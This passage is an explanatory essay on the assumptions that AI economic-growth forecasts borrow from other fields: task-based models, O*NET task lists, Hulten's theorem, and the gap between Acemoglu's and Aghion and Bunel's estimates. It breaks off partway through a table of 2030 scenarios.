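# Assumptions that forecasts of AI's economic impact take from other fields

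## What these forecasts predict and where their premises come from

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, banks, government agencies, consultancies and academic economists have published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, productivity and jobs. Their estimates of the extra growth over the coming decade range from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary that compares them. Some of that gap reflects different guesses about how good AI will get, but much of it comes from premises that forecasters took from labour economics, growth theory and studies of older machines.

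### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and real GDP is that value with price changes removed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects real GDP to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and by 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. It lists the adoption of generative AI among the things supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. The CBO's baseline therefore already includes some of AI's effect, and adding an AI forecast to it counts that part twice.

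Labour productivity is GDP per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2025). If a law firm buys its clerks better computers and they review more contracts an hour, labour productivity rises through capital deepening, which means giving each worker more machines, software or computing power. If the same clerks review more contracts an hour on the same computers because someone found a better method, both labour productivity and TFP rise. RAND, a US research organisation, counts improvements in the quality of labour as a third component of labour productivity growth, alongside capital deepening and TFP growth.

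For the same AI, then, a forecast of GDP or labour productivity will usually be higher than a forecast of TFP. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, simulate three futures for the US economy. In the middle one, called "substantial change", GDP at the start of 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but TFP is only 3.1 percent higher. Most of the difference comes from firms building up their capital stock, which becomes 13.8 percent larger. Capital earns a little over two fifths of income in that scenario, so this adds more than 5 percent to output. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent.

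Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, also forecasts TFP and GDP separately, and his figures are at the low end. He estimates that after ten years AI will have raised TFP by at most 0.66 percent and GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent. He cautions that when investment raises GDP by more than TFP, the difference does not make people better off, because they consume less to pay for the investment. He also notes that some commentators use "productivity" to mean output per worker, while others use it to mean TFP.

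The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States by the usual convention. If it falls, GDP can grow quickly while workers' total income barely rises. In the "extreme change" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32.4 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, and total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher.

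### Levels and growth rates

A level effect makes an economy richer once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster permanently. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) predicts an almost pure level effect. It projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once adoption saturates, growth returns to trend, apart from a lasting increase of 0.04 percentage points because activity shifts towards faster-growing sectors.

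A 2023 essay by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), shows how much the distinction between level and growth effects matters over a long horizon. It projects that US productivity would rise by about a third over 20 years without AI. A level effect of 18 percent, arriving over the first ten years, would bring the total rise to a little under 60 percent. If AI also sped up innovation enough to add one percentage point to growth permanently, output would nearly double.

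Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If output after T years is R times what it is today, the average annual growth rate is g = R^(1/T) − 1. An economy that is twice as rich in 15 years has therefore grown by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent, a year. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years takes growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would make the economy a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Today's growth rate of 2 percent a year would make the economy about 35 percent richer over 15 years, and 30 percent a year would make it about 50 times as rich.

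These rates are averages, so if growth climbs slowly from 2 percent, it has to exceed the average in later years to reach the same level. Small differences in the rate also add up. EIG, a US think tank, calculates that productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 would leave GDP per head 7 percent higher after a decade. Moll and Imas themselves think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that US growth per head will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Many people inside AI companies expect much faster growth.

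### The published range

Cunningham's collection covers fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, with quotations and the main assumptions for most. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. These include forecasts from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The other two are far higher. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate growth of about 18 percent a year once AI can do all work, and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, produces 30 percent.

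Most forecasts from 2026 fall on the low side of the gap. The CBO's February outlook, as reported by Fortune (2026), projects that AI will leave US output 1 percent higher by 2036. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median answer in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, against 2.0 percent in the usual medium-run baseline.

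| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US TFP | 10 years | at most 0.66% in total |
| CBO, in Fortune | Feb 2026 | US GDP | to 2036 | 1% in total |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Sept 2025 | US TFP and GDP | to 2035 | 1.5% in total |
| OECD | Dec 2024 | US TFP; US labour productivity | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points a year; 0.4–0.9 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Productivity | 10 years | 0.68–1.3 points a year |
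| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US labour productivity | 10 years after wide adoption | just under 1.5 points a year |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | May 2026 | US GDP growth, all causes | around 2030 | 2.5% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | Sept 2026 | US GDP, three scenarios | start of 2030 | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% in total |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | GDP growth, all causes | full automation within 20 years | about 18% a year |
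| Epoch AI (GATE) | March 2025 | World output growth, all causes | by 2035 | 30% a year |

The last column mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP, as well as ten-year totals and yearly rates, so its figures can't be compared directly. For example, the AI Frontiers commentary reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent (the figure in his working paper, before publication) and Korinek's 18 percent. This figure comes from dividing a yearly rate of GDP growth by a ten-year total for productivity. If both are yearly rates and 2 percent is subtracted from Korinek's figure for the growth that would have happened anyway, the difference is more than 200-fold.

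Only the all-causes rows include ordinary growth. Even Cunningham's table lists the 18 and the 30 as extra growth, though both are total growth rates. The forecasts' horizons are also hard to compare. Goldman Sachs's ten years start only when adoption is widespread, so its forecast has no calendar date. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is a rate their simulated economy reaches, and Acemoglu gives their baseline as a doubling of GDP in ten years, which averages about 7 percent a year. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

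The forecasts in the table are also not independent pieces of evidence. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, whose papers are both in Cunningham's collection, applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements took the productivity boost in their model, 1.5 points a year, from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Similar forecasts may therefore show only that several teams started from the same assumption.

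### Imported premises

An imported premise is a model structure, number or historical comparison that an AI forecast takes from research on something other than present AI, meaning the systems in use at the end of 2026. A productivity gain that researchers measured on a chatbot from 2022 or 2023 is therefore also an import. Forecasters have little choice but to import some premises, because there is not yet a record of economy-wide effects from which to project. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

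The most common borrowed structure treats work as a list of tasks. Each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and output depends on all of them. Korinek and colleagues trace this model through economic papers going back to 1998, long before large language models. A model's structure determines which effects its forecasts can include. Korinek and colleagues note that their own model leaves out some of the feedback in which research and automation speed each other up, so it cannot produce explosive growth from that source, whatever numbers go in.

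Forecasts also borrow numbers, though less noticeably. The same paper uses an elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, slow tasks hold back total output. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, a value that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used in 2022 and that comes from a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum.

Some forecasts take their premise from the history of another technology. Aghion and Bunel reason that AI would raise growth by 1.3 percentage points a year if it increased productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it did so as digital technology did in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Such comparisons look natural because AI seems to be a general-purpose technology, one that people use widely, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.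 But that classification doesn't determine which earlier technology to use, and here the choice changes the forecast by half a percentage point of growth a year.

Some premises are measurements of present AI and do not come from another field. Korinek and colleagues take the share of the economy's tasks that AI affected in mid-2026, 14 percent, from records of what people use the AI model Claude for at work. They base their starting figure for diffusion, the spread of actual use, on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms reported using AI in late 2025. Such figures still have errors. The 14 percent, for example, covers only one company's product, and Korinek and colleagues call it conservative.

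Other premises are openly stated scenario values. For 2030, the same authors suppose that AI affects 20, 30 or 50 percent of tasks, and they attach no probability to any of the three. A 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues guided the choice, and the three values span the range it rated feasible. But the authors present them as assumptions, and a reader who finds 50 percent implausible can put in another figure and see what follows. A model can also use an imported number for a parameter in one scenario and a supposition in another. One such parameter is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people in place of those lost to machines. The modest scenario has one new task for every two that AI automates, close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1987 to 2017, while the extreme scenario simply supposes that there are none.

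Imported numbers deserve more suspicion than stated ones because they tend to stay fixed while the other inputs vary. All three scenarios use σ = 0.5, so the range from 1.6 to 32.4 percent of GDP doesn't account for the possibility that 0.5 is wrong, although the paper acknowledges that published estimates run from below 1 to above 1.

A reader can test any imported premise by asking where it came from, what it was true of, whether it holds for AI now, and how much changing it would change the forecast. The value of σ comes from Humlum, who estimated substitution across three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues apply his figure to single pieces of work, which implies that a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer substitute for each other no more easily than one broad group of occupations does for another. It is seriously doubtful that this holds for AI now.

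An outdated premise may have little effect on a forecast. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel, who use the same formula but get a TFP gain ten times as large. The two papers use different labour shares, 53.5 and 57 percent, which changes the gain by a factor of only 1.07. They also use different estimates of how much of the economy AI can reach, 20 and 60 percent, which triples the gain.

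## The premise that work divides into separate tasks

Forecasters who count the tasks AI can do are using a model that economists built for other purposes. Between 1998 and 2019 economists used it to explain income gaps between countries, the rising demand for graduates and changes in the labour share. They could study these questions without deciding where one real task ends and the next begins.

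### What economists built the task model to explain

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the task-based model to a 1961 paper by the economist David Champernowne. Joseph Zeira turned it into a theory of growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) to explain why some countries adopt labour-saving machines and others do not. A machine saves wages but requires capital, so it is profitable only where wages are high. Zeira argued that productive countries therefore adopt more machines and pull further ahead. He later acknowledged that his model left no room for growth in total factor productivity and implied that the labour share would eventually fall to zero.

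Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in non-routine tasks such as solving problems and communicating. They estimated that changes in the tasks people did explained 30 to 40 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

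*Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) widened the question to the whole distribution of earnings and employment in rich countries. The model determines how tasks are divided among workers of different skill, and machines can take over tasks that people used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo turned to the labour share in papers of 2018 and 2019. In their model, automation pushes the labour share down and new tasks for people push it back up, so, unlike in Zeira's model, the share need not vanish.

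### How the model assigns work

The model starts from a list of tasks that together make up output. Suppose a worker earns *w* and completes *a* units of a task per hour, so each unit costs *w/a*. A machine that rents for *r* and completes *b* units per hour costs *r/b* per unit. Firms choose the cheaper option, so they use the machine whenever *b/a* is greater than *r/w*.

Suppose a lawyer costs $60 an hour and software costs $10 an hour. The lawyer reviews two contracts an hour, at $30 each, and the software reviews one, at $10, so the software gets the work. Negotiating a settlement takes the lawyer five hours ($300) and would take the software 50 hours ($500), so the lawyer keeps that task. If the software became twice as fast at negotiating, its cost would fall to $250 and the software would take over negotiation. The same would happen if the software stayed the same and the lawyer's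 pay rose above $100 an hour, which was Zeira's point about high-wage countries.

Economists then rank all tasks by b/a, the machine's relative advantage. Machines do the tasks on one side of a single boundary in this ranking, people do the rest, and automation moves the boundary. The ranking doesn't depend on the order in which people do the work. Tasks affect one another through prices and total output, depending on how easily one substitutes for another (σ), but the cost of a task doesn't depend on who did the one before it. In the example, negotiating costs the same whoever reviewed the contract.

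### How O*NET came to supply the list

In the theory, tasks are points on a line, so applying it to real jobs requires an actual list of tasks. Economists mostly use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which divides more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. Its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, served the same purpose for earlier decades.

The tasks listed in O*NET became the standard unit for AI forecasts in 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could halve the time each one takes. Many studies have since used their exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues warned that if jobs do not really break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Exposure Scores* that researchers who reused the scores often left out this warning.

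O*NET describes the tasks people in an occupation do, but not the order in which they do them or why one person does them all. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, builds a theory of job boundaries to explain why tasks are grouped into one job.

### From a share of tasks to a share of the work

A forecaster who goes from "AI can do half of the tasks" to "AI affects half of the work" relies on five assumptions:

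- The list covers everything the job consists of.
- Each task counts in proportion to the time or money that goes into it.
- AI can do a task inside the job as well and as cheaply as it can on its own.
- The tasks that stay with people need the same time and skill as before, and people do them equally well.
- The job keeps its boundaries.

The assumption that the list is complete is weakest for work that depends on judgement or relationships. Lund and colleagues point out that a task list leaves out the connections between tasks and any knowledge people can't put into words. In a 2026 replication they report, three newer AI models scored the same tasks. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, but were stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work. A task list therefore probably describes a translator's job better than a site manager's.

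Treating a share of tasks as a share of hours is an easier mistake to correct. O*NET rates how often people perform a task, but not how long it takes. If AI can do ten of an occupation's 20 tasks, but those ten take up only a fifth of the working week, counting tasks gives 50 percent when the right figure is 20 percent. Surveys of working time could provide the missing hours, and Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks for such data from before and after firms adopt AI.

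The other three assumptions are harder to fix because they concern how tasks depend on one another, which most research on AI has avoided studying. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that over 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. The researchers count dependence on other tasks as one of four marks of a complex task, so most of the evidence comes from work where tasks are most likely to be separable.

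### When AI runs adjacent steps together

Someone who hands a task to AI has to explain what is needed and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses this to challenge the assumption that AI costs the same inside a job as outside it. The paper models production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, called a chain, and the person then checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might ask for a finished report and let AI find the data and run the analysis along the way.

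If AI gets step i right with probability qᵢ and failures are independent, a chain of steps succeeds with probability Q, the product of their qᵢ. If each attempt takes a person t minutes of briefing and checking, and the person repeats it until it succeeds, the expected time is t/Q. Adding a step to the chain lowers Q but requires no extra check. If a person does a step in the middle instead, the AI work before and after it needs separate checks.

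As a result, AI may end up doing steps that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, a step takes 6 units of time by hand, and AI gets it right only 30 percent of the time, so a person should do it if it is considered alone. The step before it takes 25 units by hand, and AI gets it right 95 percent of the time. The step after it is easy for AI. If each step goes to whoever would do it in less time in isolation, the three take 35.4 units. If AI runs all three as a chain, they take 15.6.

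Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining O*NET with records of the tasks people had used the chatbot Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks into the most plausible sequence. Runs of AI tasks averaged only 1.45 steps, but that was longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighboring one.

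The evidence for whole workflows is thinner. If two workflows have the same share of steps suited to AI, we would expect firms to use AI less in the one where those steps are scattered. Demirer and colleagues could not detect this pattern in O*NET, but they did detect it in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had documented the order of the steps. The process data are a better test of whether order matters, but they cover a narrow part of the economy, and the researchers had to guess where AI was in use by matching the steps to O*NET tasks. All of these results are correlations.

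### Two jobs with the same share of automatable steps

A hypothetical example shows how much the arrangement of steps can matter. Two jobs each take 240 minutes by hand, in eight steps of 30 minutes. In both jobs, AI can do four of the steps and fails completely at the other four. The steps it can do are adjacent in the first job (steps 3 to 6) and scattered in the second (steps 1, 3, 5 and 7). Each time work passes to the AI and back, the worker spends 20 minutes on briefing and checking, however many steps the AI has done.

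Half of the steps in each job are automated, and the four steps still done by hand take 120 minutes. Each handover adds 20 minutes, so the job whose automated steps are adjacent takes 140 minutes with its one handover, while the job whose automated steps are scattered takes 200 minutes with its four. A forecast based on the share of tasks automated would predict 120 minutes for both.

| Minutes of human time | Adjacent job | Scattered job |
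|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 240 |
| Forecast from the share of tasks | 120 | 120 |
| 20-minute handover, AI always right | 140 | 200 |
| 20-minute handover, AI right 95% of the time on each step | 145 | 204 |
| 35-minute handover, AI always right | 155 | 240 |

In the last row, a handover takes longer than doing a step by hand, so the firm doesn't use AI in the scattered job at all. A count of tasks would still put that job at 50 percent. Savings in the table range from zero to 42 percent, and neither job reaches the forecast unless handovers are free.

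### When one weak step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory, every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything, so the product's value depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. In its model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which contradicts the assumption that the remaining tasks stay as they were.

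Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, and output is the product of the four tasks' quality. Quality is proportional to time, and two hours' work has a quality of 1, so output is 1. If AI takes over one task at quality θ, the worker has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 4/3. Output becomes θ × (4/3)³, or about 2.37θ. This is an increase if θ is above 0.42, so an AI less than half as good as the worker at that task can still raise output. If θ is 0.1, output falls to 0.24, even though the worker does the other three tasks better. A forecaster who treated the tasks as separate would instead say that AI has freed a quarter of the worker's time, which raises output by a third at most.

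The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that quality keeps rising as workers spend more time on a task. That may be plausible for a lawyer preparing a difficult negotiation, but not for a clerk typing in an address. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks complement each other, exposure indices, which add up tasks linearly, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their model also implies that firms may automate tasks in bundles, since automating one task changes what they gain from automating the next.

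Imas concludes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that pay can rise in a job that is more exposed to AI while a less exposed job disappears. A management consultant scores high on exposure but has seven or eight distinct tasks, so a consultant who no longer has to make slides can spend more time with clients. A long-haul lorry driver scores lower, but the job is mostly one task, so a firm that automates the driving saves the whole wage. Whether consulting employment also rises depends on how much more consulting clients buy when it gets cheaper.

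### Which tasks go

Two occupations can lose the same number of tasks to machines, yet pay can rise in one and fall in the other. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both occupations between 1980 and 2018. For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problem-solving that fewer people can do. Employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. For inventory clerks, computers removed the work that needed training and left counting and stocking. Employment rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

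Autor and Thompson assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. The standard task model has no such barrier, because firms can assign each task to whoever does it most cheaply. To test the idea, they compared the tasks in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with those in the 2018 edition of O*NET, and matched the differences with changes in pay and employment in 303 occupations. Pay fell and employment rose where expert tasks had disappeared, and the reverse happened where inexpert tasks had disappeared.

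Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Their evidence also comes from four decades of computers that followed explicit rules, so applying it to AI is itself a borrowed assumption. But *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the question of which tasks are automated also applies to AI. If AI takes over a quarter of an occupation's tasks, the hours saved may be the same whichever quarter it is, so a growth forecast would hardly change, but a wage forecast that ignored which tasks they were could predict a rise when wages fall, or the reverse.

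The history of computers is also evidence against the assumption that the same tasks stay grouped into the same jobs. Autor and colleagues found that task changes within occupations that kept the same name explained more than half of the shift in demand that computers caused. In an example from Gans, a hospital that starts using AI to read a radiologist's images could combine supervising the AI and talking to other doctors in one job, or hire a specialist for each. He argues that AI can change how tasks are grouped without automating any of them, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another left off.

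### The defenders' reply

Economists who use the task model can answer that it doesn't fix the size of a task. If AI always does steps 3 to 6 together, those steps are one task, and its cost includes one handover. Demirer and colleagues do this when they treat a whole chain as a single task. This answer works as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a forecaster who takes the list of tasks from O*NET. The right grouping changes as AI improves, so a list made before AI can't contain it.

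Defenders can also build complementarity into the model, and most recent versions already let slow tasks hold back output through σ. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an economy of firms with chained steps adds up to the same kind of production function that the standard model uses. But the arrangement of steps is then reflected only in the function's parameters and can't be recovered from national data. A forecaster who takes those parameters from an earlier period therefore assumes that firms still arrange work as they did then.

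The best argument for the simple count of tasks is that it has some predictive value. In Demirer and colleagues' data, occupations with a larger share of AI-suitable tasks use AI for more of their work, and this result is stronger than the one for scattered steps. Autor and Thompson find that occupations that lose tasks shrink and those that gain tasks grow, independently of expertise. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, defend the framework as a way to interpret recent labour market changes, with automation and new tasks at the centre, and show how to estimate effects that spread from one group of workers to the rest of the economy. Gans also considers task-level analysis the right place to start. A count of tasks can therefore help rank occupations by likely AI use, even if it is a poor guide to how many hours firms will save.

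How much this premise distorts a forecast depends on where the forecast's share of tasks comes from. Korinek and colleagues' figure for mid-2026, 14 percent of tasks, measures actual use, so it already reflects people's decisions not to use AI where handing work over takes too long. Their values for 2030 rely on task-by-task judgements of what is feasible, so they don't reflect those decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they leave out how occupations bundle tasks together.

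### What agents do to the premise

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An agent that completes a whole project runs a long chain. The short chains in Demirer and colleagues' data come from conversations with a chatbot and provide little evidence about long ones.

In the scattered job from the example, suppose AI still gets the four easier steps right 95 percent of the time, and a new model gets each of the other four right 60 percent of the time. Handing over any of those four steps separately would take 33 minutes of briefing and checking on average (20/0.6), against 30 minutes by hand. Counted step by step, AI is therefore still faster on only 50 percent of the job. But the firm can now hand over the job as two runs of four steps. Each run succeeds 32 percent of the time and takes 62 minutes of briefing and checking on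 average, so the job takes 123 minutes instead of 204. The adjacent job also falls to about 123 minutes, so the order of the steps no longer matters.

If the new model gets the harder steps right 90 percent of the time, one run can cover all eight steps, and either job takes about 37 minutes. The share-of-tasks forecast was too optimistic about the scattered job when AI could do only single steps. It is about right, by coincidence, for an agent that gets the harder steps right 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent, even a forecaster who has raised the share to 100 percent has to work out how much checking remains.

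These figures assume that checking eight steps takes no longer than checking one. That is optimistic, because a finished project takes more reading and errors from early steps are harder to spot at the end. Demirer and colleagues note that the mechanism still works if checking time grows with the chain, as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the step by hand. Improvement in AI can therefore have little effect for a while and then a large one, when it makes a longer chain worthwhile. Forecasters who assume a smooth relationship between the share of tasks and the amount of work will miss such jumps.

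Agents may also make the oldest version of the model more accurate. Nakamura and Zeira treat each job as a single task, which they concede is a simplification, since a taxi driver also deals with passengers and collects fares. The simplification matters less if an agent does the whole job or a whole project. Forecasts would then naturally use projects as their unit, but O*NET doesn't list projects.

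Even a project usually depends on other people's work. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, separates three kinds of dependence. In pooled work, each person contributes independently to the whole, as sales staff in different regions do. In sequential work, one person's output is the next person's input. In reciprocal work, people have to keep adjusting to each other, as an architect and a structural engineer do. Adding up tasks is safest for pooled work. Agents can absorb much sequential work by taking on the steps before and after their own. Forecasters have the least reason to treat an agent's share as separate when it does reciprocal work with people outside its control, even if it can complete many steps alone.

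## Adding up savings task by task

To add up estimated savings across tasks, many AI forecasts use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by that gain times the activity's share of output. If contract review makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

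### A rule from growth accounting

The theorem belongs to growth accounting, the method economists use to split past growth into its sources. Growth accountants know how productivity changed in each industry and want to know how much each one contributed to the national figure. This is awkward because industries sell to one another, and because workers and machines move between them. Hulten showed that neither complication matters when changes are small:

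d ln TFP = Σ λᵢ × d ln Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of activity i, and λᵢ is its Domar weight, the activity's sales divided by GDP. Industry weights can add up to more than 1, because a better steel mill also makes cars cheaper. Forecasters who apply the rule to tasks count each task once, so the task weights add up to 1.

Two activities are enough to show why the rule works. Suppose both use only labour. Activity 1 employs l₁ hours and makes A₁ units an hour, and activity 2 employs l₂ hours and makes A₂ units an hour. Both pay the wage w, and competition pushes each price down to cost, so an hour's output sells for w in either activity: p₁A₁ = p₂A₂ = w. Now AI raises A₁ by a small amount dA₁, and firms move dl hours from activity 1 to activity 2. At the old prices, the value of total output changes by

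dY = p₁l₁dA₁ − p₁A₁dl + p₂A₂dl

The last two terms cancel, because each hour that moved is worth w in both places. Dividing by Y leaves dY/Y = (p₁y₁/Y) × (dA₁/A₁), where y₁ is the output of activity 1. Output therefore grows by the activity's share of output times its productivity gain, wherever the freed hours went.

The theorem applies only to small changes, because the calculation uses the old prices and the old share.

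The last two terms cancel only if markets are efficient. Suppose a law firm with little competition charges $90 for an hour of work by someone who would produce $60 of value an hour elsewhere. Each hour that AI pushes out of the firm then costs the economy $30. If cheaper legal work instead attracts so many clients that the firm hires, each extra hour brings a $30 gain. The theorem leaves out both the loss and the gain.

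The rule also holds only if inputs stay fixed. If the freed worker becomes unemployed, or if firms buy more machines, output changes for reasons the rule leaves out.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI by treating every task as an activity. His forecast is a product:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

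He takes 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and 23 percent of those as worth automating within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. He assumes that AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up only 53.5 percent of the cost of a task, so total costs there fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a saving of 0.66 percent over ten years.

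Acemoglu considers this an upper bound, because researchers measured the savings on tasks that AI learns easily. In a second calculation, he classifies about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy and assumes that AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs on the rest. That lowers the gain to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is his guess, half the smallest saving in the experiments he reviewed.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their exposure figure, 60 percent, comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Their share worth automating, 50 percent, assumes that computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, whereas Acemoglu's baseline holds them constant. Their saving, 40 percent, is an average from three experiments, while Acemoglu averages two. They took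 their labour share, 57 percent, from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper, and he later lowered it, so there is no real disagreement on that input.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The two results differ by a factor of 10.3, which is the product of the ratios between their four inputs. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by ln 10.3, which is 2.33. The exposure ratio is 3, and ln 3 is 1.10, so exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap.

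| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap | Acemoglu's result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.00 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.17 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.48 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% | |

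Percentage points of TFP would be a poor way to divide the gap, because each step's share would depend on the order of the steps. If a forecaster starts from Acemoglu's numbers, raising exposure adds 1.3 points when it is the first step and 4.6 points when it is the last.

Four fifths of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how much of the economy AI will reach, and a sixth from different assumptions about how much it saves on a task. More experiments on time savings would not bring the two forecasts much closer together.

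Multiplying the inputs also makes the formula sensitive to moderate errors. If one forecaster sets each of the first three inputs to 1.5 times some middle value, and another divides the same middle values by 1.5, their results differ by a factor of more than 11. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year, which is Acemoglu's result, when they set every input to the lowest value they found plausible, and 1.24 when they set every input to the highest.

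The formula also treats its inputs as unrelated, although a broader definition of exposure probably brings in tasks that AI does less well. Suppose Aghion and Bunel's 50 and 40 percent hold for the 20 percent of tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed, and his 23 and 27 percent hold for the 40 percent that Aghion and Bunel add. With their labour share, the gain falls from 6.8 to 3.7 percent. Neither paper has data showing how quickly savings fall as exposure widens, but using one average for all 60 percent probably overstates the total.

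### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use nearly the same formula in their three scenarios. Instead of the share of tasks worth automating, they use diffusion, which is the share of the affected work that people actually do with AI. They express the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so a saving of 0.30 is a 26 percent fall in cost, 0.45 is a 36 percent fall and 0.80 is a 55 percent fall.

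| Input or result, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
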